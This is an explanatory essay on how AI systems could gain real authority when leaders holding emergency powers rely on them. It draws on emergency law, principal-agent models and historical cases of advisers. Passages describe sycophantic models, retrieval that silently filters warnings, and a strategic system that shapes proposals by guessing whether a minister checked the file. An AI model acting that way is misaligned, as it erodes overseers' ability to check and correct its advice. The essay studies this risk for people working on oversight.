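# How AI Systems Could Gain Authority Through Leaders Given Emergency Powers

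## Who receives emergency powers, and where does AI come in?

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only during an emergency, such as a war, an epidemic, a terrorist attack or a collapse of the power supply. They allow a president, a prime minister or a military commander to act faster than ordinary lawmaking permits, usually with less supervision from parliament and the courts. The term "empowered executive" means any human leader or office with these powers.

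Artificial intelligence (AI) could gain authority in an emergency if the emergency shifts power to an executive who then relies on AI to use it. The executive might do so because reports arrive faster than people can read them, or because the response involves thousands of small decisions that no staff could make by hand. If the executive relies on AI heavily enough, the AI system partly controls what the government does, even though a person still signs every order. Lawyers and political scientists have studied the transfer of power to executives for decades, but it is much less certain whether control then passes from executives to AI.

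### How an emergency moves power

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2016) found emergency provisions in nine out of ten national constitutions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19.

International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer for people who draft constitutions, says that emergency provisions may let a government limit or suspend some rights and, in some countries, delay elections. They may also let it set aside some institutional checks to "concentrate decision-making power in the central executive". The argument about AI depends on this last power.

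Countries differ over who may declare an emergency. In Germany parliament determines that a state of defence exists, which passes command of the armed forces to the chancellor, and parliament can also end it. The French president can take exceptional powers under Article 16 of the constitution after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council, none of whom can veto the decision. In Israel a single minister can declare an emergency. On 28 February 2026, as Israel and the United States struck Iran, the defence minister, Israel Katz, declared a special state on the home front under a civil defence law of 1951, and schools and many businesses had to close. Katz said he was convinced that an attack on civilians was highly probable. When a declaration legally depends on what a minister is convinced of, whoever supplies and sorts the intelligence already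 has some influence over whether an emergency is declared.

Bjørnskov and Voigt built an Index of Emergency Powers to compare arrangements like these, combining six sub-indices into one score. The book chapter version of *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* presents the index partly as an answer to legal scholars who hold that emergency constitutions are not suited to comparison. The index measures what constitutions allow on paper, so a high score does not show that leaders use the powers. It also omits powers granted by ordinary statutes, which can be extensive even where the constitution says little, most clearly in the United States.

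### The American case

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause, though it does have a provision on suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court. Justice Robert Jackson gave a reason in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. In a passage quoted in Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18*, he wrote that the framers knew what emergencies were and knew "how they afford a ready pretext for usurpation". The Court has never settled whether presidents have any emergency powers of their own. According to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*, presidents generally rely on Congress, which has passed hundreds of laws giving them special powers in military, economic and labour crises.

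Since 1976 the National Emergencies Act has set the procedure for using many of these laws. The president sends a proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the proclamation has legal effect only if the president specifies the laws under which "he, or other officers will act". The Act does not define an emergency, so the decision to declare one is almost entirely the president's. The powers themselves come from other statutes, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that they even include waiving rules on the disposal of garbage at sea. Little's *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* (2025) reports that a declaration can make at least 150 powers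 available. Under the declaration that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, a president can call up military reservists and keep soldiers in service past the end of their tours.

The words "or other officers" matter for AI because presidents rarely use these powers in person. A separate statute, section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, lets a president delegate functions to the head of a department or agency, or to another official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent. That official may then act without the president approving each step, although the president stays responsible.

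A president who declares an emergency can delegate the resulting powers to a cabinet secretary. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) cites section 301 among its legal bases. President Trump issued the order on 26 August 2026 out of concern that foreign-made electrical equipment might contain digital backdoors. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, it authorises the secretary of energy, in consultation with other agencies, to prohibit future transactions in such equipment and to impose conditions on what is already installed. Subordinates sometimes widen an emergency themselves. In March 2020 the secretary of homeland security restricted travel across the land borders under the COVID-19 emergency, which the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records as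 an expansion without any further executive order.

Ending an emergency is harder than declaring one. The Project On Government Oversight's fact sheet *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* explains that Congress could originally end one by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes fast-track rules that let a simple majority force a final vote, and a review every six months, but neither removes the president's veto. In 2019, both chambers voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Congress first ended an emergency under the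 Act in April 2023, when President Biden signed the resolution on COVID-19, three years after the declaration. In *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives voted to end an emergency behind tariffs on Canadian goods, but it was still listed as active that August.

Courts have done more to limit particular powers than to end the emergencies themselves. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions, does not authorise tariffs. The emergencies Trump had declared to impose tariffs under the act stayed in force.

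An emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renew almost routinely. The oldest one still in effect dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979, so the United States has been in a state of emergency continuously since then. "The hostage crisis is not currently an emergency," Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Little; presidents want to keep the sanctions. In September 2026 Trump again extended the emergency over the 2001 attacks (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Some emergencies do end, occasionally through apparent inattention. The Brennan Center notes that one on Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

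About fifty emergencies are now in force, up from around forty in January 2025. The exact figure depends on whether one counts a few doubtful entries, such as three declarations from February 2025 for which the Brennan Center lists amendments but no renewal. Its list had 91 declarations by June 2026, and the order on electrical equipment has since added another. The pace of declarations has also risen. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, which draws on Brennan Center data, counted 21 declarations by Trump, eight of them in his second term, compared with 11 by Joe Biden in four years and 12 by Barack Obama in eight. The eighth was in April 2025, and Trump has declared four more since. In Lawfare's *Bob Bauer and Liza Goitein on Emergency Powers Reform*, Bauer, a law professor at New York University, puts part of the blame on Congress, which he says was long prepared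 to cede authority it now needs to exercise.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

All of these laws assign formal authority, the recognised right to decide. The energy secretary has this authority over electrical equipment, so when the secretary bans a foreign transformer, buyers must comply.

Real authority is effective control over the outcome, regardless of who has the right to decide. Suppose engineers in the department send the secretary a list of equipment to ban each week, and the secretary, who cannot judge the software inside a transformer, signs every list unchanged. The engineers have most of the real authority, even if no statute mentions them, while the secretary still has all the formal authority.

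An AI system could take the engineers' place in this example as an adviser or as an operator. An adviser gathers and ranks information, frames options, drafts and recommends before a decision is made. For example, a model might score ten thousand imported components for risk and draft the resulting ban. An operator carries out a decision that someone has already made, for example by checking each new purchase against the ban and blocking those that match. An operator may also have to interpret the ban, because a general rule always leaves some cases open, such as whether a part counts as foreign if a domestic firm assembled it from imported boards. If the system settles thousands of such questions and nobody looks at the answers, it has a good deal of control over what the ban means.

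AI can therefore influence how emergency powers are used even if no law names it as the holder of a power. Under section 301, a president can delegate only to officials, not to a machine. But the law mostly settles who may decide and leaves open how that person decides. The secretary may consult staff, a contractor or a computer model, and may follow any of them closely. Signing an order without scrutinizing it is riskier where a law requires officials to give reasons, but a system that drafts the order can also draft the reasons.

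However, an official's use of an AI system is little evidence that the system has authority. A secretary who reads a model's ranking, asks how it was produced and rejects a third of it has taken advice but kept control. Authority comes in degrees, and the cases of interest go well beyond ordinary consultation.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse with this one

A legislature could hand decisions directly to a machine. For example, a law might require a flood barrier to close whenever a forecasting system predicts a certain water level, without an official making the decision. The machine's role would be written into the law, so legislators could debate it beforehand and repeal it later. If an AI system instead gains authority because a leader relies on it, there is no such provision to repeal, and the leader may not notice it happening.

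A leader could also use AI to seize power, for instance by having it replace soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an unlawful order. In that scenario the AI does what the leader wants, and the danger comes from the leader's aims. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein makes a related but milder argument that AI enlarges presidential power. His argument is compatible with the claim about reliance, because a president might gain power over Congress and the civil service while losing some control within the president's own office to the AI system that made the gain possible.

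### What would have to be true

For AI to gain real authority through an empowered executive, five things have to hold together:

1. Power is concentrated. The emergency has put important decisions in the hands of one leader or a small number of officials, with weaker checks than usual.
2. The leader relies on AI, for advice, for carrying out orders, or for both.
3. The AI's output changes decisions. A system that only confirms what the leader would have ordered anyway controls nothing.
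4. The leader cannot readily check the AI or replace it. Checking fails when there is a wide verification gap, the difference between what a leader is asked to approve and what the leader can check. Replacement fails when the system is indispensable, meaning too costly to do without or replace in the time available.
5. The reliance lasts, through a long emergency or from one emergency to the next. Whether AI systems outlive the crisis that brought them in is a separate matter from whether the legal emergency does.

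The legal record bears mainly on the first of these and strongly supports it, because emergency provisions exist to concentrate power. Delegation complicates this a little, because once a president has passed a power to a department, the person who relies on AI may be an official several levels down who is unknown to the public.

American emergencies seldom end, which is another reason to expect long reliance on AI. But most of the fifty or so now in force are sanctions programmes, which established offices run year after year with time to check doubtful results. A minister who expects missiles within hours has no such time, but may need the system for only a few weeks. The emergencies that make checking hard are often not the ones that last long enough for dependence to grow. Evidence that commanders defer to AI under attack would therefore not show that sanctions officials do.

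## How can an adviser with no right to decide end up deciding?

The engineers who list foreign transformers for the energy secretary to ban have influence because they know things the secretary does not. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that nearly all political leaders were in the secretary's position. In "Bureaucracy", an early twentieth-century essay that appears in *The Anthropology of the State*, he wrote that a political master dealing with a trained official is like "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a president, a parliament, a king or a people voting in referendums.

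Max Weber thought an absolute monarch was in one sense the weakest kind of ruler. A constitutional king can compare what officials tell him with what their critics say in public, whereas an absolute monarch has only the officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. By the same reasoning, a leader who uses emergency powers to sideline parliament can give more orders, but loses people who would have pointed out mistakes in the advice behind those orders.

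Weber did not think that experts always win. He pointed out that being indispensable does not by itself bring power, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies but did not gain power from it. Rulers could also defend themselves by gathering experts in councils and using each to check the others. But councils are slow, and Weber observed that they disappeared as governments came to need quick and unambiguous decisions, a need that emergencies also create.

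An adviser can also gain influence just by being close to the ruler, without knowing more than anyone else. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, is best known for defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning the emergency in which normal rules stop applying. In 1954 he wrote a dialogue about the people around the sovereign. *The Solitude of Power* (Grimaldi, 2019) quotes its premise that "even the most absolute Prince must trust reports and information". An "antechamber of power" therefore forms around every ruler. As the ruler's power grows, so does the antechamber, and the ruler loses contact with everyone outside it.

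Grimaldi finds this description perceptive but self-serving. Schmitt had faced interrogation at Nuremberg, and he wanted the Americans to see him as an intellectual who never had access to power. Neither Schmitt nor Weber worked out when a leader does better by following an adviser than by overruling one, or how much a crisis changes the answer, but two economists later did.

### A model of who really decides

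*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turns Weber's idea that authority depends on unequal knowledge into a model with two people: a principal, who has the formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. In an emergency, the principal would be the empowered executive, and a project could be any response, such as closing a border or releasing fuel reserves.

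There are at least three possible projects, and they all look the same until someone investigates. Some are so harmful that neither the principal nor the agent would pick a project without knowing which is which. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. If she approves his favourite, she can expect a fraction α of B. If she imposes her own, he can expect a fraction β of b. These fractions measure how closely their interests align, so when α is close to 1 she loses little by letting him choose.

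Both then investigate. The principal learns the value of every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. Effort costs her C(E) and him c(e), and both costs climb so steeply that neither of them ever buys certainty. What happens next depends on who has succeeded:

- If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends.
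- If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite. She approves it, because αB is better than nothing and she might do worse by choosing for herself.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that he knows and she does not. The payoffs follow directly:

Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

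Each of them increases effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. Writing C′ and c′ for the cost of that last bit of effort, the first-order conditions are:

Principal: (1 − eα)B = C′(E)

Agent: (1 − E)b = c′(e)

The principal investigates less if the agent is well informed or shares her interests, because she can rely on him. The agent investigates more if the principal is unlikely to overrule him.

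An overloaded principal learns less about each decision. In one extension, Aghion and Tirole have her supervise several agents at once, and the more attention she gives them in total, the harder each file becomes to study, so E falls. This encourages the agent, so e rises, and both changes increase (1 − E)e. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with a somewhat overloaded boss, because a boss with time to spare would overrule people too often and discourage them from looking for good projects. A prime minister in a crisis loses control in the same way, though without having chosen to be overloaded.

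The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in normal times the leader is informed 60 per cent of the time and the agent 50 per cent, but that in a crisis the leader's figure falls to 20 per cent and the agent's rises to 90.

| Outcome | Normal times (E = 0.6, e = 0.5) | Crisis (E = 0.2, e = 0.9) | Crisis, if the leader rejects whatever she cannot judge (E = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
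| Leader picks her own favourite | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Agent's proposal takes effect | 20% | 72% | 0% |
| Nobody acts | 20% | 8% | 80% |

The agent's share rises from 0.20 to 0.72 although no law has changed. The leader's overload raises it from 0.20 to 0.40, and the agent's better information raises it from there to 0.72.

The leader may not be worse off. If the agent's favourite is worth 80 per cent as much to her as her own favourite, her expected payoff, not counting effort, rises slightly from 0.76B to 0.78B because the government acts more often. If it is worth half as much, her payoff falls from 0.70B to 0.56B. A leader can therefore lose most of her control without having any complaint about the results, which makes the loss easy to miss.

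### Distrust and urgency

So far the leader has gained, on average, from the agent's favourite project. Suppose instead that she expects it to harm her. She then rejects everything she cannot judge, and the agent's real authority falls to zero. He has no reason to investigate proposals she will never approve, so e also falls to zero. Her own condition becomes B = C′(E), so she investigates more than before because she can no longer rely on him. But if overload still limits her to being informed in about 20 per cent of cases, the government does nothing in the other 80 per cent.

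If the agent can prove facts about a project, she can also refuse to sign until he shows that it is not one of the harmful ones, rather than approving or rejecting everything. She can therefore use her veto to get information even though she started with none. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify at once. If the information is soft, she can't verify it, and the agent can only suggest a project.

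The basic model gives inaction a value of zero, which is often wrong in an emergency. Suppose a proposal gains 10 if it is good and loses 30 if it is bad. If doing nothing loses nothing, the leader should approve the proposal only when she is at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. If doing nothing loses 20, because the flood is rising or the missiles are on their way, she needs to be only 25 per cent sure. In a crisis, a leader can reasonably sign proposals that she would have sent back a month earlier, even if she trusts the adviser no more than she did then.

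Aghion and Tirole analyse urgency in a separate version of their model, in which the principal starts checking only when the proposal arrives, and a project yields a benefit each hour it is in force until it becomes obsolete. Suppose the agent's preferred project is worth half as much to her as her own, and she has a 10 per cent chance of learning what she needs to know in each hour of checking. Ignoring discounting, she should keep checking only while the project has more than ten useful hours left. She would spend up to twenty hours checking a project that stays useful for thirty, but would immediately approve one that stays useful for six. An adviser with different aims might therefore hold a proposal back until there is no time to examine it, although a leader who suspects this will examine late proposals most closely.

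### When the adviser is an AI system

The part of the model in which e rises when E falls does not carry over to AI systems, because a system does not work harder when its user stops checking. If a system has the relevant information 90 per cent of the time in all conditions, it has real authority in 36 per cent of cases in the example's normal times, which is already a large share, and the crisis still doubles that to 72 per cent.

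A capable system also gives the leader less reason to investigate in calm periods. With α at 0.8, the benefit of a little more effort from her is 0.6B when the adviser is informed half the time, but 0.28B when it is informed 90 per cent of the time. She will probably let her knowledge decline before any emergency begins. The same can happen to her staff. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models a principal who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI whose choices are closer to what she wants. The person has less reason to study the options if the AI will decide. A principal who needs people to keep learning may therefore let them decide, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

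One objection to applying the model is that an AI system has no private benefit to pursue. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) raises this objection, drawing on Weber. It argues that people in organisations tend to create a gap between the right to command and actual obedience, but an AI agent pursues the objective it was given and has no interest in authority for its own sake. The paper concludes that the gap moves to whoever designs and configures the agent.

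But the model applies even to an adviser with no ambition, as long as its recommendations differ consistently from what the leader would choose with full information. The way a developer trains an AI system can produce such a difference. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested this by giving twenty two-option business scenarios to a GPT model, a Claude model and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after. In alignment training, developers fit a model to values such as honesty and safety. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to do so, and the commercial models were at least as rigid. The training also changed which stakeholders Llama put first, rather than making it neutral between them.

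A customer cannot undo this training by rewriting the prompt. Some of the rigidity is deliberate, because it also stops a model from recommending harmful things. Still, a government that buys a commercial model for its crisis staff also gets the developer's priorities. If the government adopts the model's proposals without checking them, the developer holds some of the real authority.

The system's inferences about the leader could matter too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggested using Aghion and Tirole's model to study AI that acts strategically, while calling this speculative. In most work on human control, an AI uses people's past behavior to predict whether a person will intervene. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent's beliefs about what the principal knows also matter. A strategic system could therefore change its proposal depending on whether it thought a minister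 had read the file.

### The verification gap

In the model, the cost C(E) includes everything that makes it hard for a leader to check an adviser. When the adviser is an AI, much of C(E) comes from the verification gap.

The gap depends partly on the subject. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a good checking method accepts only what is true, takes far less work than producing the answer, and cannot be fooled by a system trained to pass it. Such methods exist for mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Elsewhere people rely on human raters or other models, and a system trained hard enough to score well can learn to exploit either. A health minister has no such quick test for whether closing schools on Monday will slow an epidemic.

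An adviser can also end up deciding because it produces more work than people can check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling much faster than the cost of having people check it, and that economic pressure leads organisations to use the work unchecked rather than slow down. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares the number of decisions that need approval in a given time with the number a person can properly check. While the first number is lower, a signature means that someone has understood the decision. If a system drafts 400 orders a day and an official who can check 40 signs them all, most are approved without a proper check, and the records don't show which ones.

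Romanchuk and Bondar go further and claim that beyond some threshold, checking collapses rather than gradually getting worse. They derive this from assumptions about software teams, not from data, and one assumption is that a person must approve each decision separately. Without that requirement, the official could examine 40 of the 400 orders at random and send the whole batch back if several were wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves recommend a similar change, making someone responsible for whole batches. Their warning about automated checks is more useful. People can read a row of green lights faster than the underlying documents, so adding more automated checks can lead them to read fewer documents.

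*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as real only if the person approving can see the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it upwards. It also reports that showing people explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. An official with ten minutes per order might be able to override a recommendation, but not to review the evidence and objections or ask for further checks.

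### Dissent, routing and drafting

An adviser can take advantage of the verification gap without lying. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes three ways to do this, each from a different dynasty of imperial China, and matches each to a part of a modern AI system. In all three, the ruler keeps the right to decide, but the capacity to govern passes to whoever handles the paperwork.

An adviser can end up deciding when people who disagree are penalised and so stop reporting bad news. Niu compares this to preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they rate highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. A minister who asks whether a favoured plan will work may get a confident yes and little of the evidence against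 it.

This is the weakest of Niu's comparisons. The courtier in the Chinese case punished people for contradicting him, whereas preference training penalises a model for contradicting its user. A sycophantic system leaves the leader badly informed, but it pushes the decision towards what the leader already wanted, so the leader may lose control of the results without the AI gaining control over the choice.

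An AI adviser comes closer to deciding when it controls which information reaches the leader. Many AI systems answer questions by first searching a collection of documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, uses these to measure how similar each document is to the question, and passes only the few most similar to the language model. The leader never sees the rest and can't know what they were. If a warning about hospital capacity uses different words from a question about border closures, it may never reach the summary, even though nobody decided to leave it out.

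Niu describes a real case of routing in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for suspected fraud. Officials could in theory review each file, but once the algorithm had classified a family as high risk, the case went to strict enforcement and debt collection, and the label was almost impossible to remove. The algorithm was a simple classifier that could not generate text, so this kind of influence does not depend on advanced AI.

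The remaining way is for the adviser to write the first draft. An official can approve a good draft by signing it, but rejecting it means going back to the sources and writing another. Language models increase this difference in effort because their drafts read well even when they are wrong. Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Officials can also avoid blame by following the system, because they can point to it if the decision turns out to be wrong, whereas they would have to explain a wrong decision to override it.

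The brief in *Mata* failed because the airline's lawyers looked for the cases it cited and could not find them. A lawsuit has an opposing side with a motive to check. An emergency order often has no such opponent until it is in force, so a bad draft is more likely to take effect.

Routing and drafting both fit Aghion and Tirole's model well. Selective retrieval lowers E by making it harder for the leader to become informed, and a finished draft is a proposal she can approve with almost no effort. The two reinforce each other when one system does both jobs, because a leader who checks the draft against the summary is comparing two products of the same search.

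### Can anyone measure it?

Niu also uses data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 to test statistically whether countries that moved more of their public services online became less likely to have any AI failure recorded in the AI Incident Database. The database is a public collection of cases based largely on news reports. Niu's idea is that smooth digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them.

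The result was in the direction Niu expected. On an index from zero to one, a rise of 0.1 in online services was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the following year. This estimate uses 80 observations and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A logit model gave a result significant at the 5 per cent level, but it could use only 48 observations, from the six countries where the outcome varied. Online services did not predict the number of incidents per person.

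Even a much stronger result would be weak evidence about who decides, because the outcome tested is whether anyone publicly recorded an AI failure anywhere in the country, including at private companies. The index measures online public services, not whether ministers take advice from AI. Niu also accepts that a government that hides its failures leaves the same clean record as one that prevents them. Niu calls the test a "plausibility probe", and it gives almost no support to the three channels.

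Aghion and Tirole suggested more direct ways to measure real authority. Researchers could count how often superiors overrule recommendations, look at whose interests the final decisions serve, or see whom people in the organisation try to win over. They warned that the count can mislead because agents avoid proposing what they expect superiors to reject. A model trained on its users' approval could do the same. If a minister accepts 98 per cent of its drafts, the minister may be approving them without scrutiny, or the model may have learned what the minister likes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to plant some drafts with known errors and see how many the minister signs.

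## What happened when human advisers gained influence in emergencies?

Historians can work out what a ruler could no longer do alone in an emergency, what the adviser controlled, and how the arrangement ended, though they can't run experiments such as planting errors in the adviser's drafts and seeing how many the ruler approves. If the theory is right, advisers should have gained the most influence where the ruler was overloaded and had no other way to check them.

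### Couriers and secretaries in imperial China

In December 755 An Lushan, a frontier general, rebelled against China's Tang dynasty. The emperor fled to Sichuan, the rebels took the capital, and the war lasted until 763. The emperors needed to get orders to distant commanders quickly, and the civil service was thorough but too slow. According to Niu, the emperors gave the job to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs who became commissioners for privy affairs began as messengers and gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first.

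Niu attributes their power to this control over the queue. For example, a report of famine that arrives after the emperor has approved a campaign cannot affect his decision. But this example is hypothetical, and the eunuchs also had soldiers. World History Encyclopedia describes how the court built up a new palace army after the provincial rebellions, and by the end of the century eunuchs commanded it. In December 835 the emperor and some of his officials tried to wipe the eunuchs out. The eunuchs fought back, according to Teacup Media's *Eunuchs in Chinese History (Part 2)*, and their troops slaughtered the officials. The eunuchs would probably not have survived without troops, so the Tang case is weak evidence that controlling information is enough.

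The power of palace eunuchs in Tang China is evidence that an emergency arrangement can outlast the people in it. Li Fuguo, a eunuch who rose during the An Lushan rebellion, reportedly told a new emperor in 762 to stay inside the palace and leave outside business to him. The emperor had him murdered within months, but other eunuchs carried on his work. Their power ended only in 903, when the warlord Zhu Wen had almost all of the several thousand palace eunuchs killed. Zhu overthrew the dynasty four years later.

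The Qing dynasty's Grand Council also began during a war. In 1729 the Yongzheng emperor attacked the Dzungars, a Mongol power in Central Asia. His regular secretariat met outside the inner palace, where he could not trust it to keep military plans secret, so he gave the work to a few men close to him.

Besides secrecy, the Yung-cheng emperor had difficulty keeping track of his own orders. *Monarchs and Ministers* (Bartlett 1990) describes a hard-working but erratic ruler who wrote his decisions in red ink on reports from the provinces, then often sent them back without keeping a copy in the capital. His senior officials soon developed their own ways of keeping track, so an emperor who wanted to know what he had already ordered might have to ask his staff. The councillors and their clerks later read incoming reports, summarised them and proposed replies. They also supervised an office that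 could suppress documents before it published the official histories of military campaigns.

The council outlasted the war and its founder, surviving until 1911. In 1799 a later emperor purged Heshen, its most powerful member, and cut the number of councillors, but he kept the council.

Historians disagree about whether the emperors lost control to the Grand Council. *The Grand Council of the Ch'ing dynasty* (1985) calls it an autocratic institution that helped emperors expand their powers. Bartlett argues that monarchs and ministers could both be strong, but that the amount of work and the skill it required made it harder for the emperor to oversee his ministers. Both views can be true, because an emperor might get far more done through a council than he could alone and still decide a smaller share of it himself.

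How much the emperor decided also depended on who he was. The Yongzheng emperor read and answered reports at great length. After 1861 two empress dowagers with no experience of government ruled on behalf of a child, and in 1869 the statesman Zeng Guofan came away from an audience with them convinced that everything depended on the councillors. The council did much the same job in both periods, but it had more real authority under rulers who were less able to check its work, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

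### Churchill's scientist

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, had been Winston Churchill's friend for almost twenty years when Churchill became prime minister in May 1940 and made himself minister of defence. Churchill received figures on shipping, aircraft and food from departments that each counted differently, and he had no time to reconcile them. Lindemann ran a small statistical section, staffed mainly by economists, which reworked the numbers and reduced long reports to a page or a chart.

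The novelist C. P. Snow, who had recruited scientists for the government during the war, attacked Lindemann's influence in *Science and Government* (1961). His main example was a minute of 30 March 1942, in which Lindemann told Churchill that bombing 58 German towns could drive about a third of the German population from their homes. According to Snow, the scientist Henry Tizard thought the estimate of destruction five times too high, the physicist Patrick Blackett thought it six times too high, and a postwar survey found it ten times too high. Snow concluded that no government should have a single scientific overlord whom nobody else could challenge.

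Lindemann seems to have strengthened a decision that others had already made. The Air Ministry ordered the bombing of German cities on 14 February, six weeks before his minute. Tizard disputed the minute's arithmetic but told Lindemann that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy. Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, who wrote the official history of the bombing campaign, still thought the minute important because it helped protect the policy when it was in doubt. Thomas Wilson defended Lindemann at greater length in *Churchill and the Prof* (1995), though he had worked in Lindemann's statistical section.

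Lindemann also gave Churchill a way to check the air force's claims. In 1941 a member of Lindemann's staff compared bomber crews' reports with photographs taken during the raids. Only about one in three of the crews who said they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Churchill could now question his air marshals, but doing so made him more dependent on Lindemann.

Churchill did not always follow Lindemann's advice. At a meeting in June 1943, Lindemann doubted that Germany had a long-range rocket, but R. V. Jones, a former student of his who worked in scientific intelligence, argued that the rocket was real. Churchill accepted Jones's case, and the air force bombed the research station at Peenemünde that August. Lindemann had the same access to Churchill as before, but this time Churchill had also heard from someone else who knew the subject.

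Lindemann's influence depended on Churchill. He left government when Churchill lost the July 1945 election and returned only when Churchill did, in 1951.

### British scientists in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best documented of these cases because a public inquiry obtained the minutes, messages and private notes. In early 2020, British ministers could not work out for themselves how fast infections were spreading or how many deaths a lockdown would prevent. They relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose members agreed on a common view. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, then passed SAGE's advice to ministers.

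GO-Science (2024), the government office that supports the chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that this structure was sound. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report by the inquiry's chair (Hallett, 2025), also found that seeking a consensus had worked on balance. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, argued that a prime minister given several scientific opinions would ask which one to believe, and so rely on one person's view instead of one that many people had tested.

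Ministers were poorly equipped to check the scientific advice they received. In June 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, "finds relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand". Ministers often mistook scenarios, which show what would happen under stated assumptions, for forecasts. That autumn the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and the press attacked the modellers when the "predictions" did not come true.

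Ministers in Northern Ireland saw even less of the reasoning. A local advisory group reported to the chief medical officer there, and the ministers did not receive its minutes. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy first minister, told the inquiry she was still unsure whether the two advisers who briefed her had interpreted SAGE's work themselves or passed on the views of their London counterparts. But Hallett found no evidence that the politicians ever asked for the papers.

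Ministers also said publicly that they were deferring to the scientists. Hallett counted some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. If ministers had literally been deferring, Whitty and Vallance would have had most of the real authority over the response.

The record of the UK government's scientific advisers during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that their influence was limited. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that the government lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk, and imposed only weak ones that autumn despite warnings. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, testified that the scientists had not seen the government's scheme to subsidise restaurant meals before ministers announced it. *Lessons from the UK's handling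 of Covid-19* (2022) argues that at critical times policy took too little account of the scientific evidence. On 20 September 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson also met scientists who dissented from the mainstream advice, including Sweden's state epidemiologist.

The slogan is poor evidence of who made the decisions, because leaders have a reason to exaggerate an adviser's influence when a decision is painful. Vallance thought people had at times wanted to "slightly hide behind" the science, and Alex Thomas, an expert witness, called the slogan a shield for unpopular decisions.

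The country did not necessarily benefit when ministers kept control, either. The inquiry found that a short lockdown in late September or early October 2020 might have shortened or prevented the second national lockdown.

The scientists' special position faded as the emergency ended. SAGE published all its minutes on 29 May 2020 and routinely published later ones, so outsiders could compare the advice with the decisions. It stopped meeting about COVID-19 in early 2022.

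### Rulers who removed their advisers

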